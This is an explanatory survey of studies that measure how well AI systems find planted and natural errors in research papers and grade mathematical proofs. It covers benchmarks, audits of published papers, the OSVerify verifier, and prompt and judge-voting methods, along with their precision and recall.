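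The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, but the severity labels do not always match how hard an error is to find. Among general errors in the machine-learning papers, the capable systems found 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the middle level and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones were typos and the like, while the middle level included conflicts between a paper's methods and its results, and references to evidence that the paper never presents. The 45% is the most relevant figure for someone who wants a model to check reasoning.

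When the panel of three judge models was split or unsure whether a review had found an error, one of the models decided again using the full paper. This happened in about a third of cases but changed only 2.7% of all verdicts. One of the researchers judged 132 cases from a single paper without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

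### What instructions and tools added

The long instructions helped the weaker models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 11.9% to 37.3% on astrophysics and from 11.1% to 51.1% on machine learning, while GPT-5.5 gained less than one percentage point on astrophysics and 17 points on machine learning. A 471-word version that named the four types of error, with brief examples, produced most of the improvement.

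Tools helped only when the instructions got the agent to use them. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts. It found 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the 36.7% that the same model found without tools. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found 61.0%, compared with 53.3% for the model alone. The improvement was in numerical and mathematical errors, which a script can check. The machine-learning papers had fewer equations and numbers to check, and tools made no significant difference there.

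Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical always downloads them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seemed better. More of the citation errors there, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, could also be caught with general knowledge.

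Computer algebra contributed less than Skepthical's design might suggest. Skepthical found 31 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but only seven appeared in the report from its mathematics part, and most of the others came from the models that read the whole paper. Skepthical did not find significantly more errors overall than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt, which found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the long instructions cost roughly $0.55 and took about two minutes.

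Skepthical and Claude Code each found most of the numerical errors, but their successes were almost uncorrelated, so each could catch some that the other missed. An editor who can afford both might do better to use them together.

### False alarms on clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies to count false positives. GPT-4.1 extracted the definite objections from each review and left out the tentative ones. Two judge models then checked objections about citations against the cited papers, and three judge models checked general objections against the paper itself. Python code tested objections about numbers, and Skepthical's own mathematics component tested the mathematical ones. These checks classified each objection as a real issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

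Their false-positive rate is calculated out of all flags raised on the clean copies, not out of all correct items. The clean copies had no planted errors but could still contain the authors' own mistakes. If a system found one of these, they counted the flag as correct, whereas under SPOT's scoring it would have been a false positive.

By this measure, false alarms were uncommon. Excluding the two small open-weight models, all nine systems had rates below 9% on astrophysics, and six had rates below 10% on machine learning. The other three, the single models with the long instructions, had rates of 11.5% to 22.7% on machine learning. Among the systems that found most of the errors, Skepthical had the lowest rate, with 3 false flags out of 106 on astrophysics and 4 out of 99 on machine learning.

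Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with the short instructions found about the same share of errors, but 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags on the clean astrophysics copies were false, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. With the full instructions, GPT-5.5's rate on astrophysics fell to 3.4%, but it found fewer errors.

Half of all the false positives were mathematical. On clean papers, the judging process rejected 30% of the mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning, but only 3% of the general flags. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since Skepthical's mathematics part made them. Using that part as the judge could also favour Skepthical, because an objection that has already passed its check is likely to pass again.

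The low overall false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. The judges' votes on whether a planted error had been found correlated at 0.90 or higher. Their votes on general objections to clean copies correlated at between 0.32 and 0.58, and nobody compared those votes with a human's verdicts. Ambiguous flags also lower the false-alarm rate, because they count in the total but not as false.

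The false alarm rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false flags out of 131 (9.2%) with the one-sentence request and 9 out of 69 (13.0%) with the long instructions.

A tool with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many objections to a clean paper. Skepthical raised about seven flags per clean astrophysics copy, and the judges accepted nearly all of them or called them ambiguous. Most papers have small faults, so an author can learn something from such a list, but an editor who wants to know whether a paper is sound still has to work out which flags matter.

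### When the request is for a review

GPT-5.5 found more than 60% of the planted errors when asked only for a referee report. Weaker models often write a review without mentioning the error. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), Dycke and Gurevych made counterfactual papers by adding a logical error to copies of real papers. They asked models for ordinary reviews, measured how much the reviews' attention to soundness changed, and found that the models often missed the errors.

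Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 of these papers for a more direct test in *ProReviewer*. Each paper had one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion, and a system got credit only if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. Their own system, also called ProReviewer, logs the paper's claims as it reads, marks each as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and uses the open questions to decide what to read next.

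ProReviewer mentioned 27% of the errors. Six other systems, including three that ran on a model about 50 times larger than ProReviewer's, mentioned between 2% and 21%. ProReviewer had recorded some of the errors it missed in its log but left them out of the review.

Two human reviewers checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews, and the 172 log entries behind them, for false statements. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries described the paper accurately. A common mistake was to read a number from the wrong row or column of a table, which can lead to an objection that is logical but based on the wrong number.

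*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) measured the effect of asking models to check a paper as well as review it. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Most contradicted another statement or misdescribed a figure. He collected reviews from two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B.

With an ordinary request, the two models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract with the tables and the text with the figures. With the ordinary request, neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. When given the figures as well as the text, the models found fewer errors and gave higher scores. When given only the text, they still described figures they had not seen in half of their reviews.

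Alharbi also tested whether the authors' reputation affected the reviews. Each model was given the same papers with no authors named, with affiliations to highly ranked universities, and with affiliations to invented institutions that sounded small. Neither the detection rate nor the scores changed significantly. Qwen's average score, for example, was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones.

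This is reassuring about bias, but only for two older models that reviewed poorly under every condition. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including the clear rejections, which human reviewers scored 3.4 on average. Because the models scored every group so highly, they had little room to favour famous authors. Stronger models could behave differently, and Alharbi notes that earlier studies did find a preference for prestigious affiliations.

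### Noticing a flaw and naming it

In all of these tests, a model has to find an error in a long paper. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter texts, mostly worked solutions and arguments, from medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. For the science questions, experts revised wrong solutions drafted by a model until a non-expert was likely to believe them. The tested models had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, identify the flaw.

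On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. These models are from early 2025 or before, so newer ones would probably do better at both tasks.

One clinician had similar trouble with answers to medical exam questions, rejecting 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones. The clinician identified the listed error in only 34% of the flawed answers scored for this. Almost all the models did better, but in Lojban a human expert beat every model by a wide margin.

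Recchia and colleagues also asked models and programmers to criticize arguments about whether a computer program worked. Both were much worse at finding the flaw when the argument had reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning. The programmers' descriptions of the flaw matched the answer key only 26% of the time in these cases, compared with 60% when the conclusion was wrong. Some of this gap may reflect disagreement about what the flaw was. But a wrong conclusion also gives the critic a clue, and tests like FLAWS, in which every error breaks a claim, are weak evidence of how well models find errors without that clue.

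### How natural the planted errors are

A planted error often contradicts something that the experimenter left unchanged. Alharbi kept such contradictions deliberately, so that a reader could find each error from the paper alone. Many of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted also conflict with another passage, such as a count of 14 galaxies changed to 140. Authors make slips like these too, but when an author starts a paper or a prose argument from a false assumption, the rest is usually consistent with that assumption, so no passage contradicts it.

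FLAWS comes closer to this kind of error, because the models that planted its errors could edit several passages at once and its filters removed many direct contradictions. That may partly explain why GPT-5 found only 39.1% of those errors while GPT-5.5 found more than 60% of the errors in the other benchmark. GPT-5.5 is also a newer model. FLAWS is unrepresentative in a different way, because real authors also make the easy mistakes that its filters removed.

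Errors that passed the filters can still be odd. With its planted error, the collusion paper gives a formula that did not produce the real results it reports. The closest natural equivalent is a paper that describes its method wrongly, which is a different problem from a method that doesn't work.

None of these studies ran the same systems on planted and natural errors in comparable papers, so their scores are better for comparing systems than for predicting how many real errors a system would find. The mix of error types alone can change a score greatly. Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of each type, and GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 61.3% of those in astrophysics papers. Its score would have been about 33% if three-quarters of the errors had been in citations, and about 70% if only a tenth had been.

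## Auditing published work with a detector and a checker

Researchers can also test a checker by running it on published papers that have no list of known errors, then having experts review what it flags. This measures the checker's precision on natural errors, including ones nobody had noticed, but it takes a lot of expert time.

Two public projects ran into this problem in early 2025. Steve Newman started the Black Spatula Project after a paper with a simple arithmetic error led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the project had analysed about 500 papers with models such as OpenAI's o1, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. It is unclear whether that is a share of the flags or of the papers. Newman told *Nature* that the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the flags.

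Matt Schlicht founded the other project, YesNoError, which processed far more papers. Its cryptocurrency token lets users request priority audits, according to CoinDesk. The project went through more than 37,000 papers in two months, but when heise online covered it, most of its flags still needed a human check. An undated YesNoError page, *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, lists 40,318 papers and 3,544 potential issues, or about one issue for every 11 papers. Either the page dates from soon after those two months or the audit slowed down.

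The Black Spatula Project's website lists tasks from around the start of 2025 for volunteers and models, but no results. Zhang and Abernethy credit the project with inspiring their proposal to use models as checkers rather than reviewers. The project also pointed volunteers to the collection of withdrawn papers that Son and colleagues used for SPOT.

### Two calls to GPT-5

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues at Together AI, NEC Labs America, Rutgers and Stanford audited published papers with an automated checker. They had people check a sample of the errors it flagged. The checker first prompts GPT-5 to list a paper's objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations, contradictions and claims that don't match the reported results. The prompt excludes novelty, writing quality and the choice of experimental design.

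A second call to GPT-5 then examines each listed mistake and removes the false positives. It also marks a mistake as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. An invalid proof would usually count as substantive, while a reference to the wrong equation would not. The whole process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

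Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues, the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the flags. About 27% of the papers had at least one flag the checker marked as substantive.

To measure precision, the team drew 60 papers at random from those with a substantive flag and examined all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found an average of 60.0% of them over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

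### A flawed proof of injectivity

One of the confirmed mistakes was in a 2021 paper on graph neural networks, which turn a graph (a set of nodes joined by links) into a numerical representation. The paper's theorem stated that the network is injective, meaning different graphs always get different representations, if each of its component functions is injective.

In this network, every node starts with a value, and each layer computes a new one from the node's old value and the values of the nodes that link to it. A final function, *R*, then pools the values that the end nodes (those with no outgoing links) had at every stage. *R* receives these values as a multiset, an unordered collection that keeps repeated values.

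The proof started with two graphs that had the same representation. It used the injectivity of *R* to conclude that the graphs had the same end nodes and that each end node had the same values in both. GPT-5 flagged this step. The injectivity of *R* shows only that the two pooled collections are equal, and a collection doesn't record which value came from which node. The rest of the proof relied on that information.

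The human reviewer found a counterexample, which shows that the theorem is false, whereas a gap in the proof alone would not. The counterexample uses two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, and a single-layer network that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The layer is injective, since no two inputs give the same output.

| | First node | Second node | What *R* receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | 0, then 1 | 2, then 3 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
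| Graph B | 1, then 0 | 3, then 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |

The graphs start with different values, but *R* receives the same four numbers from both, so it must give both graphs the same representation. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and correcting the proof would not fix it. GPT-5 was right to flag the problem, but a person had to show how serious it was.

Another flag concerned a 2020 paper on optimal control that divided the probability a policy assigns to an action by the probability that uniform random sampling assigns to it. The policy was deterministic, so it put all its probability on a single point. A continuous uniform distribution gives any single point a probability of zero, so the ratio is undefined. The reviewer found that the error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

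### How far the audit's figures can be trusted

The 83.2% precision may not apply to the whole audit. All 60 papers in the sample had a substantive flag, while nearly three-quarters of the 2,500 papers did not, and nobody measured precision on those. It could be higher there, because a wrong cross-reference is easy to identify, or lower, because the checker may have reported doubtful errors when it found no clear ones.

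The average of 4.66 also counts flags, not confirmed mistakes. If 83.2% of all flags were correct, about 3.9 of the average paper's flags would be real mistakes. If the checker also found only 60% of the real mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5. The last estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones.

The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Later files more often included appendices, but the number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues used only the first ten pages of each paper. Sixty papers are too few to show whether precision changed over the years, so some of the rise could come from false positives.

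Members of the team that built the checker confirmed the flags. They also had GPT-5's explanation in front of them, which can make a weak objection look convincing. Mixing in some flags already known to be false would have shown how often they accepted a bad one. These problems matter less for the published examples, because readers can follow the counterexample or see that two passages give different numbers.

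Most of the 53 rejected flags came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, so a correct convergence rate of 1/√*n* became 1/*n*, and the checker reported this as an error in the paper. Another paper clearly defined *Z* as a vector of probabilities, but machine-learning papers often use *z* for something else, and the checker reported that *Z* was not a probability vector.

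The checker and the humans mostly agreed on which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the humans marked 86 as substantive and the checker marked 76, with 62 in common. If they had chosen independently, only about 25 would have overlapped. But someone who read only the flags the checker marked as substantive would have missed 24 of the humans' 86. One published example is the false claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checker called this mistake minor, and the human reviewer called it substantive.

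The checker can also suggest corrections. In the test, it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct, so it proposed correct fixes for 65% of the mistakes. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 75.8%, which is actually the share of proposed fixes that were correct.

### Why precision was 83.2% here and 6.1% on SPOT

The best model on SPOT, o3, had a precision of only 6.1%. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies decided whether a flag was correct. Bianchi and colleagues accepted any flag that a person judged to be right, while Son and colleagues accepted only flags that matched an error the paper's authors had admitted.

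The audit's checker would also have scored low under SPOT's rule. If each of the 60 papers had one admitted error and the checker had found 60% of them, its precision would have been 11%. If it had found only 21.1%, which was o3's recall, its precision would have been 4%, lower than o3's own.

Son and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that, judging from their case studies, real errors outside their list were highly unlikely. But the case studies covered only a few papers. Across the 83 papers, o3's recall and precision work out to about 315 flags per run, of which only about 19 matched an admitted error. The specialists assessed a small share of the rest. Son and colleagues advised anyone who doubts the list is complete to look at recall instead of precision.

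The audit found 263 mistakes in 60 papers that had passed peer review, so their reply is hard to accept as a general rule. But scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. The specialists in the SPOT case studies rejected nearly all the extra flags they examined, and o3's precision was only 29.5% even in the test by Zhang and Abernethy that judged its flags on their merits. GPT-5 is newer than o3, a second call filtered its flags, and its instructions limited it to mistakes with a clear right answer. Each of these probably raised its precision.

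SPOT's list contains only errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, while the audit also counted wrong cross-references and typos in formulas. 86 of the audit's 316 flags (27%) were useful to a reader who cares only about substantive mistakes. The share is probably lower in ordinary papers, since every paper in the sample had at least one flag that the checker had marked as substantive.

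### Missing assumptions in the *Annals of Mathematics*

Models have also found errors in theorem statements from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the statements of the main results of 50 papers, but not their proofs, into Lean by hand. They reviewed each translation themselves before asking AI models to audit it.

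The audit used existing models, running Claude Fable 5 first, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The models were prompted to find any difference between the Lean version and the paper, and were advised to test special cases or try to disprove the statement.

The models found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 papers and mistakes in the team's translation of 11 others. In the remaining seven, they found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption.

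Browning and colleagues describe nearly all of the slips in the papers as trivial. One theorem puts an upper limit on a positive quantity, and the limit includes the logarithm of a size. If that size is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the limit, but a positive quantity can't be at most zero. The theorem needed the condition that the size is at least 2. Another paper left out the condition that a set is non-empty. Although 14% of these theorems were false as published, that figure alone would give a very misleading impression of the journal.

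The 11 translation mistakes are better evidence of the models' ability, because specialists had already reviewed those statements and missed the problems. The models also had the unusual advantages of being able to compare two versions of the same claim and test special cases in Lean.

Browning and colleagues reviewed the models' findings by hand but do not report how many they rejected, so the audit's precision is unknown. Some evidence suggests that few false statements remained after the audit. By October 2026, outside groups had submitted machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are true, although each may still differ from the one in its paper. The sample also favoured theorems that are easy to express in Lean, and the team rated 36 of the 50 at the lowest of five difficulty levels.

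### OSVerify and the cost of a wrong rejection

A group mostly at Stanford has applied the detector-and-checker design to mathematical proofs. The group includes James Zou, who also worked on the audit of machine-learning papers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, OSVerify, in which a proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller parts of it. A validator classifies each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial.

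OSVerify is designed to limit false positives. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so a checker that rejects one may cause researchers to miss a discovery. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold. Nie and colleagues set this threshold so that the system rejects no more than a chosen share of correct solutions, such as 5%, and then measure how many flawed ones it rejects.

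They compared it with asking the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole solution and setting a threshold on the share of rejections. They deliberately used weaker models, to imitate problems beyond a checker's own ability. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected with a false-positive rate of at most 5%:

| Method | Putnam100 (university competition) | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
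|---|---|---|---|
| 16 verdicts on the whole solution | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The design relies on the assumption that confirming an error is easier than finding one. In one comparison on the research problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two tasks involve different items, so the comparison is not exact.

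Checking the proposed errors also takes a lot of compute. On Hard2Verify, the validator used about half of all the tokens. But rejecting a solution whenever any of 16 verdicts was negative could not keep the false-positive rate below 10% on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval.

These test sets are small. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that FirstProof-Eval has 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allows one wrong rejection. For the results in the table, Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same solutions they used to score the system. A user who must choose the threshold in advance would probably get somewhat worse results.

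Nie and colleagues then used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions all held after revision, so a referee who rejected papers for these mistakes would have turned away 11 with correct main results.

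The paper does not report how many false flags OSVerify raised on the 11 preprints. A checker that made 50 objections to each preprint, one of them correct, could have achieved the same result. The 5% limit doesn't rule this out, because it comes from short solutions and weaker models, and a long paper gives a checker many more chances to raise a false flag.

Two other cases compare OSVerify with ordinary AI reviews. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the draft, and it suggested fixes.

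The other case was a manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture of the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed it, but OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then caught another error that again invalidated the proof.

The Manin case suggests that the procedure can matter more than the model, since the older model succeeded where newer ones had failed. But Liu helped build OSVerify and presents these cases to show its strengths. The cases don't measure how often an ordinary review catches something that OSVerify misses.

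Some evidence suggests that OSVerify doesn't object to everything. Nie and colleagues paired it with a system that writes proofs, and OSVerify accepted proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of ideas connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. Human experts later confirmed all three proofs.

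## Grading whole mathematical proofs

OSVerify collects possible errors and judges them one at a time. A simpler and more common method is to give a model a problem and a complete proof and ask whether the proof is correct. Most tests of this method use problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Experts mark each proof on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and researchers compare the model's verdict with the expert's mark.

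### Good averages, unreliable single marks

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems. Google DeepMind's internal models wrote the solutions, and human experts marked them from 0 to 7. A 7 means the solution is complete and rigorous, a 6 that it has minor errors, a 1 that it is mostly wrong but contains something relevant, and a 0 that it is worthless.

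ProofBench, from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, uses the same scale. It contains 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems.

Luong and colleagues asked five models to sort the solutions in IMO-GradingBench into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%.

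The same paper reports a much more encouraging result for ProofAutoGrader, an automatic grader that also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 170 internal systems, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' scores.

These results are compatible because the correlation compares each system's average score over 30 problems. A grader that marks one bad proof too high and one good proof too low can still get the average right. ProofAutoGrader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem, while the models in the sorting test saw only the problem and the solution. Luong and colleagues looked at individual marks and found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. They recommend using it alongside human graders.

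More recent models vary a lot in how leniently they grade. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT use to test models on mathematics. The researchers had three models grade solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then reviewed every solution themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0% of the available marks. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 itself gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own solutions 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after human review.

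The two weaker graders were therefore too generous, mostly to solutions with real faults. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human reviewers is impressive, but the reviewers worked after the models had marked the solutions, which may have brought the two sets of marks closer together.

### How much the prompt matters

Naik and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models to judge whether individual proofs were correct, without reference solutions. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. In the first two sets, the researchers counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks.

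Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to flawed and correct proofs. Averaged over three prompts, the models' scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. This range is narrow given how much larger the leading models are.

Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. One prompt gave few instructions, another asked for a mark out of 7, and the third told the model to go through the proof strictly, step by step. The strict prompt lowered every model's balanced accuracy, with a drop of 27.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 on the high reasoning setting.

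Under the strict prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading one step at a time may miss how the whole proof resolves an apparent problem. For example, a proof might state a claim and justify it a paragraph later.

They also measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a model gives the same verdict in three separate runs. The smaller models were up to 25 percentage points less consistent than the leading ones. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 76.8% of the proofs. All the models became more consistent when they reasoned for longer. A consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it rejects every proof, but a model that gives different verdicts on the same proof must be wrong in at least one run.

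### How a flawed proof gets through

The smaller models' main weakness was leniency. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models did, while their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues read the cases where models accepted flawed proofs and found two common patterns across all the models.

A judge model sometimes repeats an invalid step and approves it. GPT-OSS-120B did this with an olympiad proof that combined several inequalities invalidly. A simple error of this kind is subtracting one inequality from another. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 are both true, but subtracting the second from the first gives 2 > 3, which is false.

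In the other, the judge fills a gap in the proof without mentioning it. A second proof did not cover all the required cases, and GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and accepted the proof. The error can be hard to notice because the judge's argument may be correct and the theorem may be true, even though the author hasn't proved it. Informal arguments leave out far more steps than olympiad proofs do, so they give a judge many more chances to make this mistake.

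Different instructions caught both errors. The model found the invalid inequality when told to identify the premises of every step and check that the conclusion follows from them. It found the missing case when told to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. The repair prompt uses the model's habit of filling gaps, since every gap it fills becomes a reason to reject the proof.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

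Naik and colleagues then looked for a set of prompts that would let GPT-OSS-120B find as many errors as possible. They took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini located and explained each error using a correct solution and the marking scheme. The researchers checked 15 of its explanations by hand.

The researchers had Claude Code write and revise a set of prompts so that, with at least one of them, GPT-OSS-120B would find the listed error in as many flawed proofs as possible. A separate call to GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the reported error matched the listed one, so rejecting a proof for the wrong reason did not count.

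The search ended with 12 prompts that together caught all but 3 of the 140 errors. No single prompt came close to that. With the harshest, which told the model to assume that the proof was wrong unless it was absolutely convinced otherwise, the model found 108 errors. Another prompt asked the model to seek counterexamples to every lemma in the proof, and the resulting verdicts differed from those under a general strict prompt on 51% of the problems.

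This is good evidence that the model can recognize most of these errors when given a relevant hint. It is weaker evidence about new proofs, because Claude Code developed the prompts on the same 140 errors. Naik and colleagues asked for general prompts, but some of the wording is quite specific. For example, the counterexample prompt includes a warning about the effect of removing an edge from a star-shaped graph. IMO-GradingBench has only 30 problems, so a hint that fits one problem could help with dozens of proofs.

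The same prompts gave less consistent results with other models. GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in only 90. For each model, about 85% of the reported errors matched the listed ones.

Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts rejects it would also work poorly. On the full IMO-GradingBench, one prompt alone rejected 37.3% of the correct proofs, so all 12 together would reject at least that many, and probably more.

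The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The search produced a vote among 12 calls. Five use one general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialized prompts, such as one that checks whether the conditions of every cited theorem hold. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so a correct proof still passes if up to four calls wrongly object.

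With this vote, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search for the first set of prompts didn't use ProofBench, so the improvement probably doesn't come from hints about particular problems.

Varying the prompts mattered. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt, and worse than the mixed vote. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the mixed vote, because when a model is unsure about a proof, the vote tends to be close to the threshold and can fall on either side.

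GPT-OSS-120B probably still makes many of the same mistakes whichever prompt it gets. On IMO-GradingBench, the vote over its 12 calls accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. If the calls had made their mistakes independently, the vote could have done this well even if each call caught only 53% of the flawed proofs and rejected 24% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Single calls were more accurate than that, averaging at least 76.6% for every model in the study.

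A stronger model can also reject most flawed proofs without the vote. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, but it rejected more of the correct ones than the vote did.

### Requiring three judges to agree

A vote can also combine the judgments of different models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three inexpensive open-weight judges: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Each saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof. Grayzel counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass, so a proof with a small slip could count as correct in his study but flawed in Naik and colleagues' study.

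Grayzel compared a majority rule, under which a proof passes if at least two of the three judges accept it, with a unanimous rule, under which all three must accept it. On ProofBench, the unanimous rule raised precision, the share of accepted proofs that were correct, from 0.786 to 0.887. It lowered recall, the share of correct proofs that were accepted, from 0.819 to 0.585.

When "positive" means that a proof contains an error, the same results look like this:

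| Test set and rule | Flawed proofs rejected (recall) | Correct proofs rejected (false-positive rate) | Rejections that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench, majority | 84% | 9% | 95% |
| IMO-GradingBench, unanimous | 93% | 22% | 89% |
| ProofBench, majority | 94% | 18% | 95% |
| ProofBench, unanimous | 98% | 41% | 90% |

On ProofBench, the unanimous rule rejects two-thirds of the flawed proofs that the majority rule accepts, but it more than doubles the number of correct proofs rejected. This could be worthwhile for someone who plans to build on every proof that passes, but it would not be for someone looking for a rare correct proof among many failures.

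The high precision in the last column depends on most of the test proofs being flawed (66% in IMO-GradingBench and 78% in ProofBench). If 10% were flawed and the judges performed as they did on ProofBench, only 37% of the majority rule's rejections would be correct, and 21% of the unanimous rule's.

Some of the judges' mistakes were on borderline proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, all three judges accepted 45 proofs that the experts had failed, but 32 of those had an expert mark of 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to mark a proof worth 5 as either a clear fail or a pass. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 mark 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the three judges on 18. Its decision often depended on which standard to apply, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

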